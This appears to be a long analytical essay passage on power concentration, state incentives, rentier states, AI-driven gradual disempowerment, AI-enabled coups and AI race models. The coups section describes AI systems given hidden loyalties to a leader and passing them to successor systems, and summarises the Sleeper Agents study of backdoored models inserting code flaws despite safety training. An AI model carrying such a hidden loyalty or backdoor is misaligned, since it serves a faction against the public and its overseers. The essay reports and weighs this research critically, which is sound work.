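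But in public, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that science did not yet understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes in 2013. Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against investing in them. That is a reason to read their account of the company's motives with some care, but anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record.

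This fits Kemp's picture of insiders who gain while others bear the risk, but it fits his emphasis on secrecy less well. Five of the twelve documents were papers in the scientific literature, and the company's average projection was close to that of independent academics and governments. Opening Exxon's files in 1985 would have embarrassed the company, but governments would have learned little about the climate that they could not have learned elsewhere.

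The study also does not measure how much the denials delayed action. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, attributes the delay primarily to the fossil fuel industry and the wealthy people who benefit from it, which seems too strong. Richard Heede calculated in 2014 that 90 producers of coal, oil, gas and cement accounted for 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751. That makes responsibility look concentrated, but investor-owned companies such as Exxon accounted for only about a third of that share, and states or state-owned companies accounted for the rest. Most of the emissions came from customers burning the fuel.

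### The companies that build AI

Only a few companies have the money and computing power to build the most advanced AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the main ones. It notes that Microsoft has backed OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic.

AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 on lobbying the American federal government in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, still far less than the more than $24 million Meta spent in 2024 on all its interests. When Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for a 2024 study, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments discuss. The experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. These are the opinions of a small group,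 so they are more useful for identifying where companies may have influence than for measuring how much they have.

In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch the political fund Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to a group backing candidates who want more safeguards. Companies in the same business, facing much the same competition, have therefore funded support for opposite policies. This is some evidence against the view that incentives fully determine which policies companies support, though a company can also benefit from a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself.

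The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* reports that 98 per cent of the technology industry's donations went to Democrats in 2020, but by late 2025 nearly three-quarters of its political spending went to Republicans, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. Elon Musk was the biggest donor, so the second figure partly reflects his views. Neither figure shows what the donors received in return.

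The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a much worse outcome, in which AI as capable as people concentrates the world's economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions. He presents this as an unlikely extreme, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. He thinks AI differs from earlier automation partly in its importance to national security, which could make governments reluctant to break up an AI company for fear of weakening themselves against their rivals.

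### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

The people who warn about these dangers may also have interests. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small and unrepresentative group has defined existential risk according to its own values. Bostrom's definition depends on humanity's potential, which he has described largely as reaching the highest feasible level of technology. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

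They note that most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that very rich donors fund a disproportionate share of it. They think this affects the field's advice. Someone who believes that a good future requires very advanced technology will tend to recommend building AI safely, and may not seriously consider delaying or stopping it.

Their criticism applies more to claims that depend on a preference for a particular kind of future, such as the claim that slow technical progress is a catastrophe, than to warnings about nuclear war. They accept that people with very different values can agree that extinction would be terrible. The interests of the people who give a warning also don't show that it is false. Oppenheimer's committee was highly unrepresentative, yet it wanted to stop a weapon that its members could have built their careers on.

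Cremer and Kemp also warn that governments use catastrophes to take more power. The threat of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to let its president order a launch alone, and to allow much greater secrecy in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive could use more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. Countries that grant such powers may be worse governed in other ways, so the powers may not have caused the deaths. But the nuclear example is still a problem for anyone who wants a strong state to manage existential risk.

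They also doubt that competition forces societies to adopt powerful technologies, though Dafoe's argument implies that it often does. They write that water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines in the early industrial revolution, but factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many desperate people needed work. This shows that a technology can spread because it suits its owners. But cheap labour also helped those owners undersell their competitors, so private gain and competition both favoured steam in this case.

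### Few culprits or bad incentives

Voters and consumers often want what these groups supply. Polls in early 1950 found that a large majority of Americans favoured building the hydrogen bomb. In 2018 the French government dropped a planned fuel tax increase after weeks of protest, much of it by people who needed their cars to get to work.

Voters in Washington state rejected a carbon tax in 2016, with about 41 per cent in favour, when the oil industry spent little against it. In 2018 oil companies supplied most of the $31 million raised against a similar measure, and about 43 per cent voted for it. The comparison is rough, because the two proposals would have used the money differently and some environmental groups opposed the first one. Still, it suggests that voters would probably have rejected both measures without the oil companies' campaign.

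States can also defeat very powerful companies. The British East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India, but Parliament took its territories away in 1858. In 1911 the United States Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, which controlled most American oil refining. Neither action removed the incentive behind the company's conduct. Britain went on ruling India for almost ninety years. Two of Standard Oil's successors went on selling oil and became Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999.

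If a few people were the main problem, replacing them should change what their organisations do. In 2021 a small investment fund, Engine No. 1, persuaded shareholders to elect three new directors to ExxonMobil's board because it thought the company was unprepared for a world that used less oil. Two years later the company agreed to buy a large American oil producer for about $60 billion. This is weak evidence, because three directors out of twelve could not set policy on their own, but it fits the view that anyone who runs an oil company will be under pressure to sell oil. If a company dropped a safety rule only because its competitors had no such rule, that would also suggest that replacing its leaders might change little.

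The Soviet Union had no private arms makers or shareholders, yet by the mid-1980s it had more nuclear warheads than the United States. A state can therefore build an excessive arsenal without private companies profiting from it. But the heads of Soviet weapons ministries and design bureaus gained from larger programmes, so the Soviet case doesn't rule out the possibility that officials' interests helped drive the buildup.

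American generals, contractors and members of Congress wanted budgets and jobs as much in 1995 as in 1985, but the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union was gone. Over about a decade, US military spending fell by roughly a third after inflation, and the stockpile of nuclear warheads fell by more than half. These insiders evidently could not keep spending at its old level without an enemy. They may have kept it from falling further, since even at its lowest the United States spent several times as much on its armed forces as any other country.

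## When a powerful state serves its people and when it does not

Some of what the United States spent to compete with the Soviet Union also benefited civilians. In 1958, the year after the Soviets launched the first satellite, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded teaching in science, mathematics and languages and provided loans to university students. The government wanted more engineers, but the loans also helped many young people get degrees they could not otherwise have afforded. The third premise, that what adds to power often differs from what serves people, has to allow for many cases like this.

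States have usually needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which lets those people ask for something in return. If that is the main reason powerful states have so often served their people's welfare, a state's power should be less likely to benefit its people when the state can get money and soldiers some other way.

### A bandit who stays

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that even a completely selfish ruler has reasons to want prosperous subjects. He had read that people living under a Chinese warlord in the 1920s preferred him, despite his heavy taxes, to the roaming bandits he had driven off. A roaming bandit takes everything, because the next one will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit, who settles down and keeps the others out, does better by taking only part, so that people have a reason to plant again.

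Suppose some villagers would grow 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxed them, and grow one sack less for every percentage point of tax.

| Tax rate | Harvest | Ruler's share | Left for the villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The ruler collects the most by taking 50 per cent of the harvest. He will also pay for improvements, but only if they add more than twice what they cost him, because he receives only half of the gain. If an irrigation ditch costs him 10 sacks, he digs it only if it adds more than 20 to the harvest. He refuses if it adds 15, because his share would be 7.5.

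Olson and Martin McGuire later compared this ruler with a ruling majority that also earns income in the economy. Suppose the majority earns 60 per cent of all income, taxes everyone at 30 per cent and keeps the revenue. From each extra sack it gets 0.3 in tax and 60 per cent of the remaining 0.7, or 0.72 in total. The ditch that adds 15 sacks is now worth 10.8 sacks to the majority, so it digs the ditch. The majority is as selfish as the bandit, but it bears more of the harm from high taxes and gets more of the benefit from public works.

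Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra tested Olson's idea in eastern Congo, where armed groups could choose between raiding and settling. When the price of coltan, a bulky ore that miners can't easily hide, rose sharply in 2000, armed groups settled at the mines and taxed the output. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, armed groups settled and collected taxes in the villages where miners spent their earnings. He found that households were better off where an armed group had settled.

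Olson's argument also requires that the ruler expect to stay in power. A king who thinks he will be overthrown next month has the same incentives as a roving bandit. Garfias's *Elite Competition and State Capacity Development* finds that rulers in post-revolutionary Mexico invested little in the state while rival factions threatened them, and more when their rivals were weak and they could expect to stay in power longer.

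The theory explains why almost any settled government is better for people than raiding, but it gives much less reason to think that the most powerful government is the best one. The villagers keep 64 sacks when the tax is 20 per cent, but only 25 at the rate that gives the ruler the most revenue, which he could spend on his army.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and workers

Olson's villagers can resist taxation only by working less, but people who can hide or move their money can bargain with the ruler. This is one reason Tilly's war-making kings had to make concessions to wealthy subjects. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* describes a common view that the result was a fiscal contract, in which subjects paid for protection. On this view, the state's new institutions could later provide other public goods.

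Experimental evidence supports part of this view. The economist Jonathan Weigel studied a campaign that collected property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most residents had never paid a formal tax. About 12 per cent of owners paid in the taxed neighbourhoods, and almost nobody did elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or hand in an assessment of its work, a rise of nearly a third. So taxation made people demand more from the state, though the experiment can't show whether the state then gave them more.

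Rulers have also needed soldiers. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026), a review of explanations for the rise of democracy, notes that most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars. Britain gave the vote to all adult men and most women over 30 in 1918, after conscripting millions. But conscription did not always bring democracy. Prussia had a conscript army for most of the nineteenth century, yet gave richer men more voting power until 1918. Countries could also extend the vote for other reasons, as New Zealand did when it let women vote in 1893 without asking them to fight.

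Fear of revolution is a rival explanation for democracy. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, is said to have wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that such fear was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's aircraft to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is weak evidence about Grey's motives, since crowds can also frighten a government by striking or refusing to pay taxes, which doesn't require many guns.

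The need for skilled workers gave governments and employers a reason to pay for schools. Von Knebel points out that this reason was weak for any single factory owner, because the benefit took decades to arrive and went mostly to other people. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found another motive in Chile. After the civil war of 1859, the government expanded primary schooling most where people had rebelled, because it hoped to teach obedience. Children still learned to read, which was good for them. But a state that depends on its people can respond by trying to change what they want, and cheaper propaganda would make that response more attractive.

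### Whose support a ruler needs

Rulers need some people's support more than others'. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues proposed that leaders serve the people whose support keeps them in office. The book calls these people the winning coalition, and the larger group from which a coalition can come the selectorate, which gives selectorate theory its name.

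Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend either on clean water, worth $500 to every inhabitant, or on cash for supporters. If 1,000 army officers keep the leader in power, they will prefer the cash, because each can have $1 million. Five million voters would get only $200 each, so a leader who depends on them does better to provide the water. The choice changes once the leader needs more than two million supporters, because each one's share of the cash falls below $500. This is true even if the leader's character stays the same.

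A leader can also pay supporters less when the selectorate is large. If those 1,000 officers come from a pool of 100,000 who would do just as well, an officer who helps a rival take over has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of belonging to the rival's coalition. So he will stay loyal for much less than $1 million, and the leader can keep the difference or spend it on more troops.

King Leopold II of Belgium also ruled the Congo Free State, which was his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament and a growing electorate, while in the Congo he needed only a small private army and some companies. His agents there forced villagers to collect rubber, and took hostages, burned villages and killed people when deliveries fell short. Many historians think the population fell by millions, though there was no census to measure it. Leopold's character can't explain why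 he treated Belgians so differently, since the same man ruled both countries. The protection people get from being needed is also limited, because a state can serve its own people well and still do great harm to foreigners.

The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is less clear. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the original tests had not properly separated the size of the winning coalition from other features of democracy, and that most of the results disappeared in a corrected analysis. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues ran new tests and maintained that most of the results held. The broader idea has some support from within the United States, where U.S. states with competitive parties have spent more on education, health and transport, and that spending has been associated with longer lives and lower infant mortality. But two parties can compete for voters for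 reasons that have little to do with how many supporters each needs.

### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from resources such as oil, so it depends less on taxing its people. If rulers listen to their people because they need taxes, oil income should make them listen less.

Michael Ross tested whether relying on oil exports makes countries less democratic in a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, allowing for income, religion and earlier levels of democracy. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would be about 1.5 points less democratic, on a scale from 0 to 10, because of its oil. But oil-rich countries may also be less democratic for reasons he didn't measure. Many of them are in the Middle East, for example, where some neighbours without oil are not democratic either.

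In a 2011 paper, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, in some cases going back to 1800, and reported that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. Michael Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the long period hid a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so less of it reached rulers. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries, and from that point Ross and Andersen found that oil did hold back democracy, in Haber and Menaldo's own data. The reply is convincing because the theory of the rentier state should have predicted this result, since oil doesn't free a ruler from relying on taxpayers until the money reaches the treasury.

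Kevin Tsui studied how oil affects democracy by looking at oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than politics. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq originally had, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy after thirty years. Discoveries of that size are extremely rare, so most oil countries would see a far smaller effect.

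Luis Martínez came closest to isolating the role of taxes. He compared Colombian towns that received more oil royalties with towns that collected more property tax after officials updated the land register. Extra tax revenue improved local schooling, health and water services more than extra royalties did.

A state can become less democratic and still provide for its citizens. Kuwaiti citizens pay no income tax and get free schooling and health care, because their rulers can afford to keep them content. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, and the services continued. But Kuwaitis now have few ways to object if a later emir spends the money on something else. Most of Kuwait's residents are foreign workers, who do much of the labour and whom the government can send home.

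Norway is the standard counterexample. It had responsible parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage from 1913, long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It puts its oil revenue into a national fund, from which governments are supposed to spend only about 3 per cent a year, and it has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. This is good evidence that an established democracy can survive a windfall. It is weaker evidence that a democracy could survive if the state no longer needed its taxpayers, because Norwegians still pay high taxes. Established democracies also do not always survive oil wealth. Venezuela had been a democracy for four decades before Hugo Chávez came to power in 1999 and began to dismantle its checks on the president, with the help of oil money.

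### Inventions that favour unequal states

Technology can also change how much a state needs its people. *Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) takes up Peter Gourevitch's question of how far the international system shapes domestic politics (*The Second Image Reversed*, 1978). It argues that competition favours whatever form of state is most effective, and that new technology can change which form that is. A useful invention can therefore make people worse off if it helps unequal states more than equal ones.

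Invented numbers make the argument easier to follow:

| | Power before | Welfare before | Power after | Welfare after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal state | 10 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Unequal state | 8 | 3 | 14 | 4 |

The invention makes both states stronger and their people better off. But it also makes the equal state, previously the stronger of the two, the weaker one. If the equal state is conquered or has to copy its rival, its people's welfare falls from 8 to 4. They would have been better off if the invention had never been made, and no single state could have protected them by refusing to use it.

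Grain was a useful crop, but in early history it may also have made it easier for some people to live off the work of others. Wheat and barley ripen all at once and keep well in storage, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry off the harvest. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali found that complex hierarchies tended to develop where cereals were much more productive than roots and tubers, rather than simply wherever land was fertile.

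Athens's reliance on oared warships gave the poor more political influence. A trireme needed 170 rowers, most of them too poor to buy armour, and the city's power in the fifth century BCE depended on them. An Athenian pamphleteer of the time who was hostile to democracy admitted that it was fair for the poor to have a large say, since they rowed the ships. But the rowers also helped Athens extract tribute from dozens of other cities.

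*Something New out of Africa* (Sharman, 2023) connects the slave trade with the formation of African states. Land was plentiful and people were scarce, so rulers cared more about controlling people than territory. When foreign traders began to buy captives in large numbers, a ruler who caught and sold them could buy guns, while one who refused risked having his own people captured. The most effective state in these conditions could be one that preyed on its neighbours.

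The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, shows why the argument should not be applied too quickly. This labour-saving machine did enormous harm by making cotton plantations far more profitable after 1793. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Yet the slave states lost the Civil War because the North had more people, factories and railways. An invention can spread an unequal system of work for decades without making the states that rely on that system the strongest.

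Railways are the case most relevant to the future. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by letting governments move and feed them, and that accurate long-range weapons made mass armies less useful in the late twentieth. People did not begin losing the vote when governments needed fewer soldiers, as we might expect if they had won it because of that need. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963 and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and both countries still hold competitive elections. Rights can outlast the conditions that helped produce them, at least for fifty years and while the state still needs workers and taxpayers.

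Competition also shapes some states more than others. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* uses the Oyo Empire in West Africa and Mysore in southern India to argue that competition matters only where states can already reach each other easily. Trade also puts pressure on states, and it can either improve institutions or help bad ones survive. In a model by Levchenko (2010), trade between countries with the same technology starts a "race to the top", in which both have to improve their courts and property rights. But in another model, in *Institutional Specialization*, countries that share power and countries that don't sustain each other through trade, so the comfort of people in one country may depend partly on bad government in another.

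### When the state no longer needs people

The most ambitious argument that powerful states will stop serving their people is about AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans it. They think governments, economies and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these institutions have needed people to function. We hardly notice this dependence because it has always been there.

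Wages have made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems come to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, most income and tax revenue will come from AI. A government that wants money will then gain more from supporting data centres than from supporting schools. They compare such a government to a rentier state.

Governments need soldiers and police, so they have to avoid angering the people they recruit them from. Soldiers can also refuse orders. Tunisia's army declined to save President Ben Ali in January 2011, and he fled. AI could replace many soldiers and police with autonomous weapons and with surveillance systems that identify protesters before a protest begins. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) lists similar ways AI could strengthen states, and adds propaganda tailored to each person's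 weaknesses.

Officials and judges also check the state's power, because they apply the law with some discretion. If AI systems draft the laws, interpret them and decide cases, the law may become too complicated for people to use without an AI system of their own. Citizens might still vote, but for politicians who mostly approve what their AI systems recommend.

States that see this coming might hold back, but doing so puts them at a disadvantage against their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic policy or regulation to fall behind countries that hand more of the work to AI. This connects their argument to selection for power, because the process requires only that some states go ahead and the rest respond.

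Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the profits of AI and shared them out, this would fix the economy but make people depend on the state just when it has less reason to listen to them. At worst, they think, people might lose the means to feed and house themselves. In a milder outcome, people would stay rich but no longer decide how their societies develop. They consider both outcomes existential catastrophes because the loss would be permanent.

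Studies of oil suggest that its revenue does weaken governments' accountability, but the effect takes decades, and oil has not ended democracy where it was already strong. If AI revenue has a similar effect, we would expect it to weaken some governments' accountability without destroying accountability everywhere. But oil replaces only taxpayers, and the rulers of oil states still need people to staff their ministries and guard their palaces. Bahrain has reduced its reliance on its own citizens, most of whom are Shia, by recruiting many of its police and soldiers from Pakistan, Jordan and other Sunni-majority countries. When mass protests began in 2011, these forces stayed loyal and suppressed the protests with help from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. AI could replace taxpayers, officials and soldiers at the same time, and we can't infer from the data on oil how a state would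 behave after that.

The argument about rivalry depends on how much keeping people in charge weakens a country. Suppose human judges, ministers and commanders make a country's economy 1 per cent smaller. Any great power could bear that loss, as countries already bear larger ones from being governed less well than others. But if keeping people in charge lowers growth by one percentage point a year, the country's economy will be about half the size of an otherwise equal rival's after 70 years. Kulveit and colleagues seem to have this compounding loss in mind, but they don't estimate it. Keeping people in charge could also make a country stronger for a while, since a government that hands its defences to unreliable software weakens itself.

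### Coups that need few people

Someone could also use AI to take power deliberately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examined this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), starting from the fact that seizing a state has always required a lot of help. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament building, some of the commanders and soldiers were slow to follow orders. Enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down, and martial law ended after about six hours.

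Davidson and his colleagues describe how AI could let a few people seize power without needing many others to help. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a hidden loyalty, and those systems might pass it on to later ones they help design. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade far better than anyone trying to stop it. The people seizing power could be heads of government, generals or AI company executives. If one of them succeeded in the strongest state, it might be a step towards a permanent global dictatorship.

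Some evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Inserting flaws in code is much simpler than working secretly for a person over many years, so the result supports only part of the scenario.

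The report recommends that developers and governments let outsiders inspect AI systems for hidden loyalties, give several institutions access to the most powerful systems, and build systems that refuse to help with coups. These measures are sensible, but rivalry between states makes most of them harder to carry out. A government that fears foreign spies will let fewer people inspect its best military systems, so a hidden loyalty is more likely to go unnoticed.

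People's refusal to follow orders was never a fully reliable check on rulers. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and his troops went in with the rest. Elected leaders can also weaken democracy without using the army. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* describes how many now do this from the inside by harassing the press, packing or ignoring the courts, and defying the legislature. AI would help these leaders too, since a leader already in office has to replace or win over fewer people than a general staging a coup.

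### Whether voters could keep control

Competition between states has driven economic growth, schooling and, at times, wider voting rights, and it may still favour governments that answer to their people. Von Knebel cites an estimate that becoming democratic eventually makes a country about 20 per cent richer per person. A working paper from CITP, a British trade policy research centre, finds economic costs in US states where democracy has weakened. However, von Knebel thinks much of democracy's advantage comes from educated workers, willing soldiers and well-informed decisions. If AI supplies these to dictators as well, the advantage could shrink or disappear.

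Pensioners are a better reason for hope, because they show that a group can do well out of the state without being very useful to it. Most of them no longer work, they pay less tax than they used to and armies don't recruit them, yet rich democracies spend more on pensions than on their armed forces. Pensioners are treated well partly because they vote in large numbers, and partly because younger people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that human workers still pay for the pensions and human officials still count the votes. That is true, but the people who benefit from the state don't have to be the same people who are useful to it.

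Ownership might also protect people. If citizens held shares in AI companies, directly or through a national fund like Norway's, they would have an income that did not depend on their work. But a share is worth something only while courts enforce the owner's rights. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the state arrested him in 2003. It later broke up his oil company, Yukos. Ownership is most useful to people who can still influence the government in other ways.

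In a post called *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit complained that replies of this kind tend to move the problem around. Asked how people will keep their economic power, those who give these replies say that the state will redistribute income. Asked what will keep the state accountable, they point to voters or culture. Kulveit objected that they never explain how all of these safeguards could hold up at once. He was also impatient with the reply that well-behaved AI systems will work out a solution for us. He is right that each safeguard needs support from the others, but this has always been true of constitutional government. Courts depend on governments to carry out their rulings, and governments depend on courts to settle disputed elections, yet in many countries the arrangement has lasted for generations. Kulveit needs to show that AI would weaken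 all the safeguards faster than people could repair any of them.

AI advisers that truly worked for ordinary people could make it easier for them to understand complicated laws, notice when a policy harmed them and organise against it. Voters fail to do these things today mostly because they have little time and information. But advisers would not restore people's power to strike or refuse to fight, and they would help only if the companies that supply them, and the governments that regulate those companies, did not interfere with them.

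Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute an earlier step in the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that companies and public bodies will take decades to adopt advanced AI widely, and that much human work will become specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. If they are right, states will need people for a long time, and voters will have many elections in which to correct mistakes. Slow adoption doesn't fully answer the argument, because Kulveit and colleagues already describe a gradual process, but it makes their claim that the loss would be irreversible harder to defend.

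Recent democratic decline weakens both sides' arguments. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that just over a quarter of humanity lives in a democracy, down from almost half in 2016. Much of that fall comes from the contested reclassification of India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people. But Von Knebel reports that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and that only about a fifth of democracies in which such a decline begins avoid breakdown. Nearly all of these governments still depended on human taxpayers, soldiers and officials, yet voters often failed to keep control of them. Anyone who trusts voters to control a state that no longer needs them has to explain that failure. It also suggests that being needed protects people less than *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes.

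## How rivalry raises the risk of catastrophe

The fourth premise is that states and companies competing with modern technology can cause irreversible losses, including human extinction. Bad government, by contrast, can end, and people can recover the rights they lost, as they did when Spain, Chile and South Korea became democracies after years of dictatorship.

According to Founders Pledge, rivalry can make war more likely, make accidents more likely, and spread dangerous technology to more countries and groups. Accidents can involve a rushed design, a failure that officials hide, or a warning that nobody passes on, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

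### From rivalry to disaster

Rivalry could lead to catastrophe most directly through war between great powers. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would dim the sun and ruin harvests for years. Some researchers think much less smoke would rise high enough to do this. Even under Xia's estimate, over a billion people would survive and might eventually rebuild.

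A war might continue past the point where people would have given up if leaders gave machines control of it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which leaders program fleets of drones to strike back whenever a rival crosses a line. Each counterattack crosses another line, and a leader who tries to stop the process looks weak at home. The machines keep fighting while the people on both sides die out. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates how such a war could happen but is not evidence that one is likely.

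Rivalry also leads states to build dangerous technology sooner. The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get it first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was far from having a bomb, but the work continued. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. Without the war, somebody would probably still have built the bomb, perhaps a few years later. The delay would have helped only if governments had used it to agree on controls, and nobody knows whether they would have.

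The Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, shows how rivalry can lead to dangerous haste and secrecy. Its managers were rushing to match the American bomb, and from 1949 they dumped radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. In 1957 the cooling system of a waste tank failed and the tank exploded. The authorities moved about 10,000 people away but did not publicly admit the explosion until 1989. The CIA learned of an accident there within a few years and also kept quiet, so engineers in other countries who stored similar waste could not learn from it.

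Similarly, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research, and that the race's secrecy would weaken public debate about the risks.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how a race reduces safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Since precautions take time, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

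Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. It would then succeed with probability of about s − d, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the trailing team gets 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The trailing team has no reason to overtake if s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which is true when s is at most d/e. The leader can therefore choose safety of d/e, or full safety if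 d/e is more than 1, without giving the other team a reason to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The technology and the lead are the same in all three rows. At an enmity of 1, the teams accept an 80 per cent chance of disaster, although neither would gain from a disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain, and so does doubling the lead. The model can therefore be used to argue for reconciliation, or for the most careful team trying to get far ahead. But trying to get ahead makes things safer only if it widens the lead, and the lead may stay the same if the rival speeds up too.

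Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens with more teams and different amounts of information. This table uses their formulas with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the largest possible lead in capability counts twice as much as giving up all safety.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
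| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in this race because each team is less likely to win. A team's own safety matters to it only if it wins, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability strongly affects who wins. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

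More surprisingly, information about capability gives teams reasons to cut safety. A team that knows it is weak does so to make up for its weakness, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to do so to stay ahead. Teams without this information have neither reason. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and capability matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

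These results depend on strong assumptions. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what others do later. There is a single winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Every precaution slows a team down, whereas in practice an unreliable system can slow it down too. The teams agree on how dangerous each level of safety is, but real teams may cut precautions because they don't believe in the danger.

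### What newer models change

Teams in a real race can watch each other and slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. The firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, because racing is then no longer in their interest. At intermediate levels of danger, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

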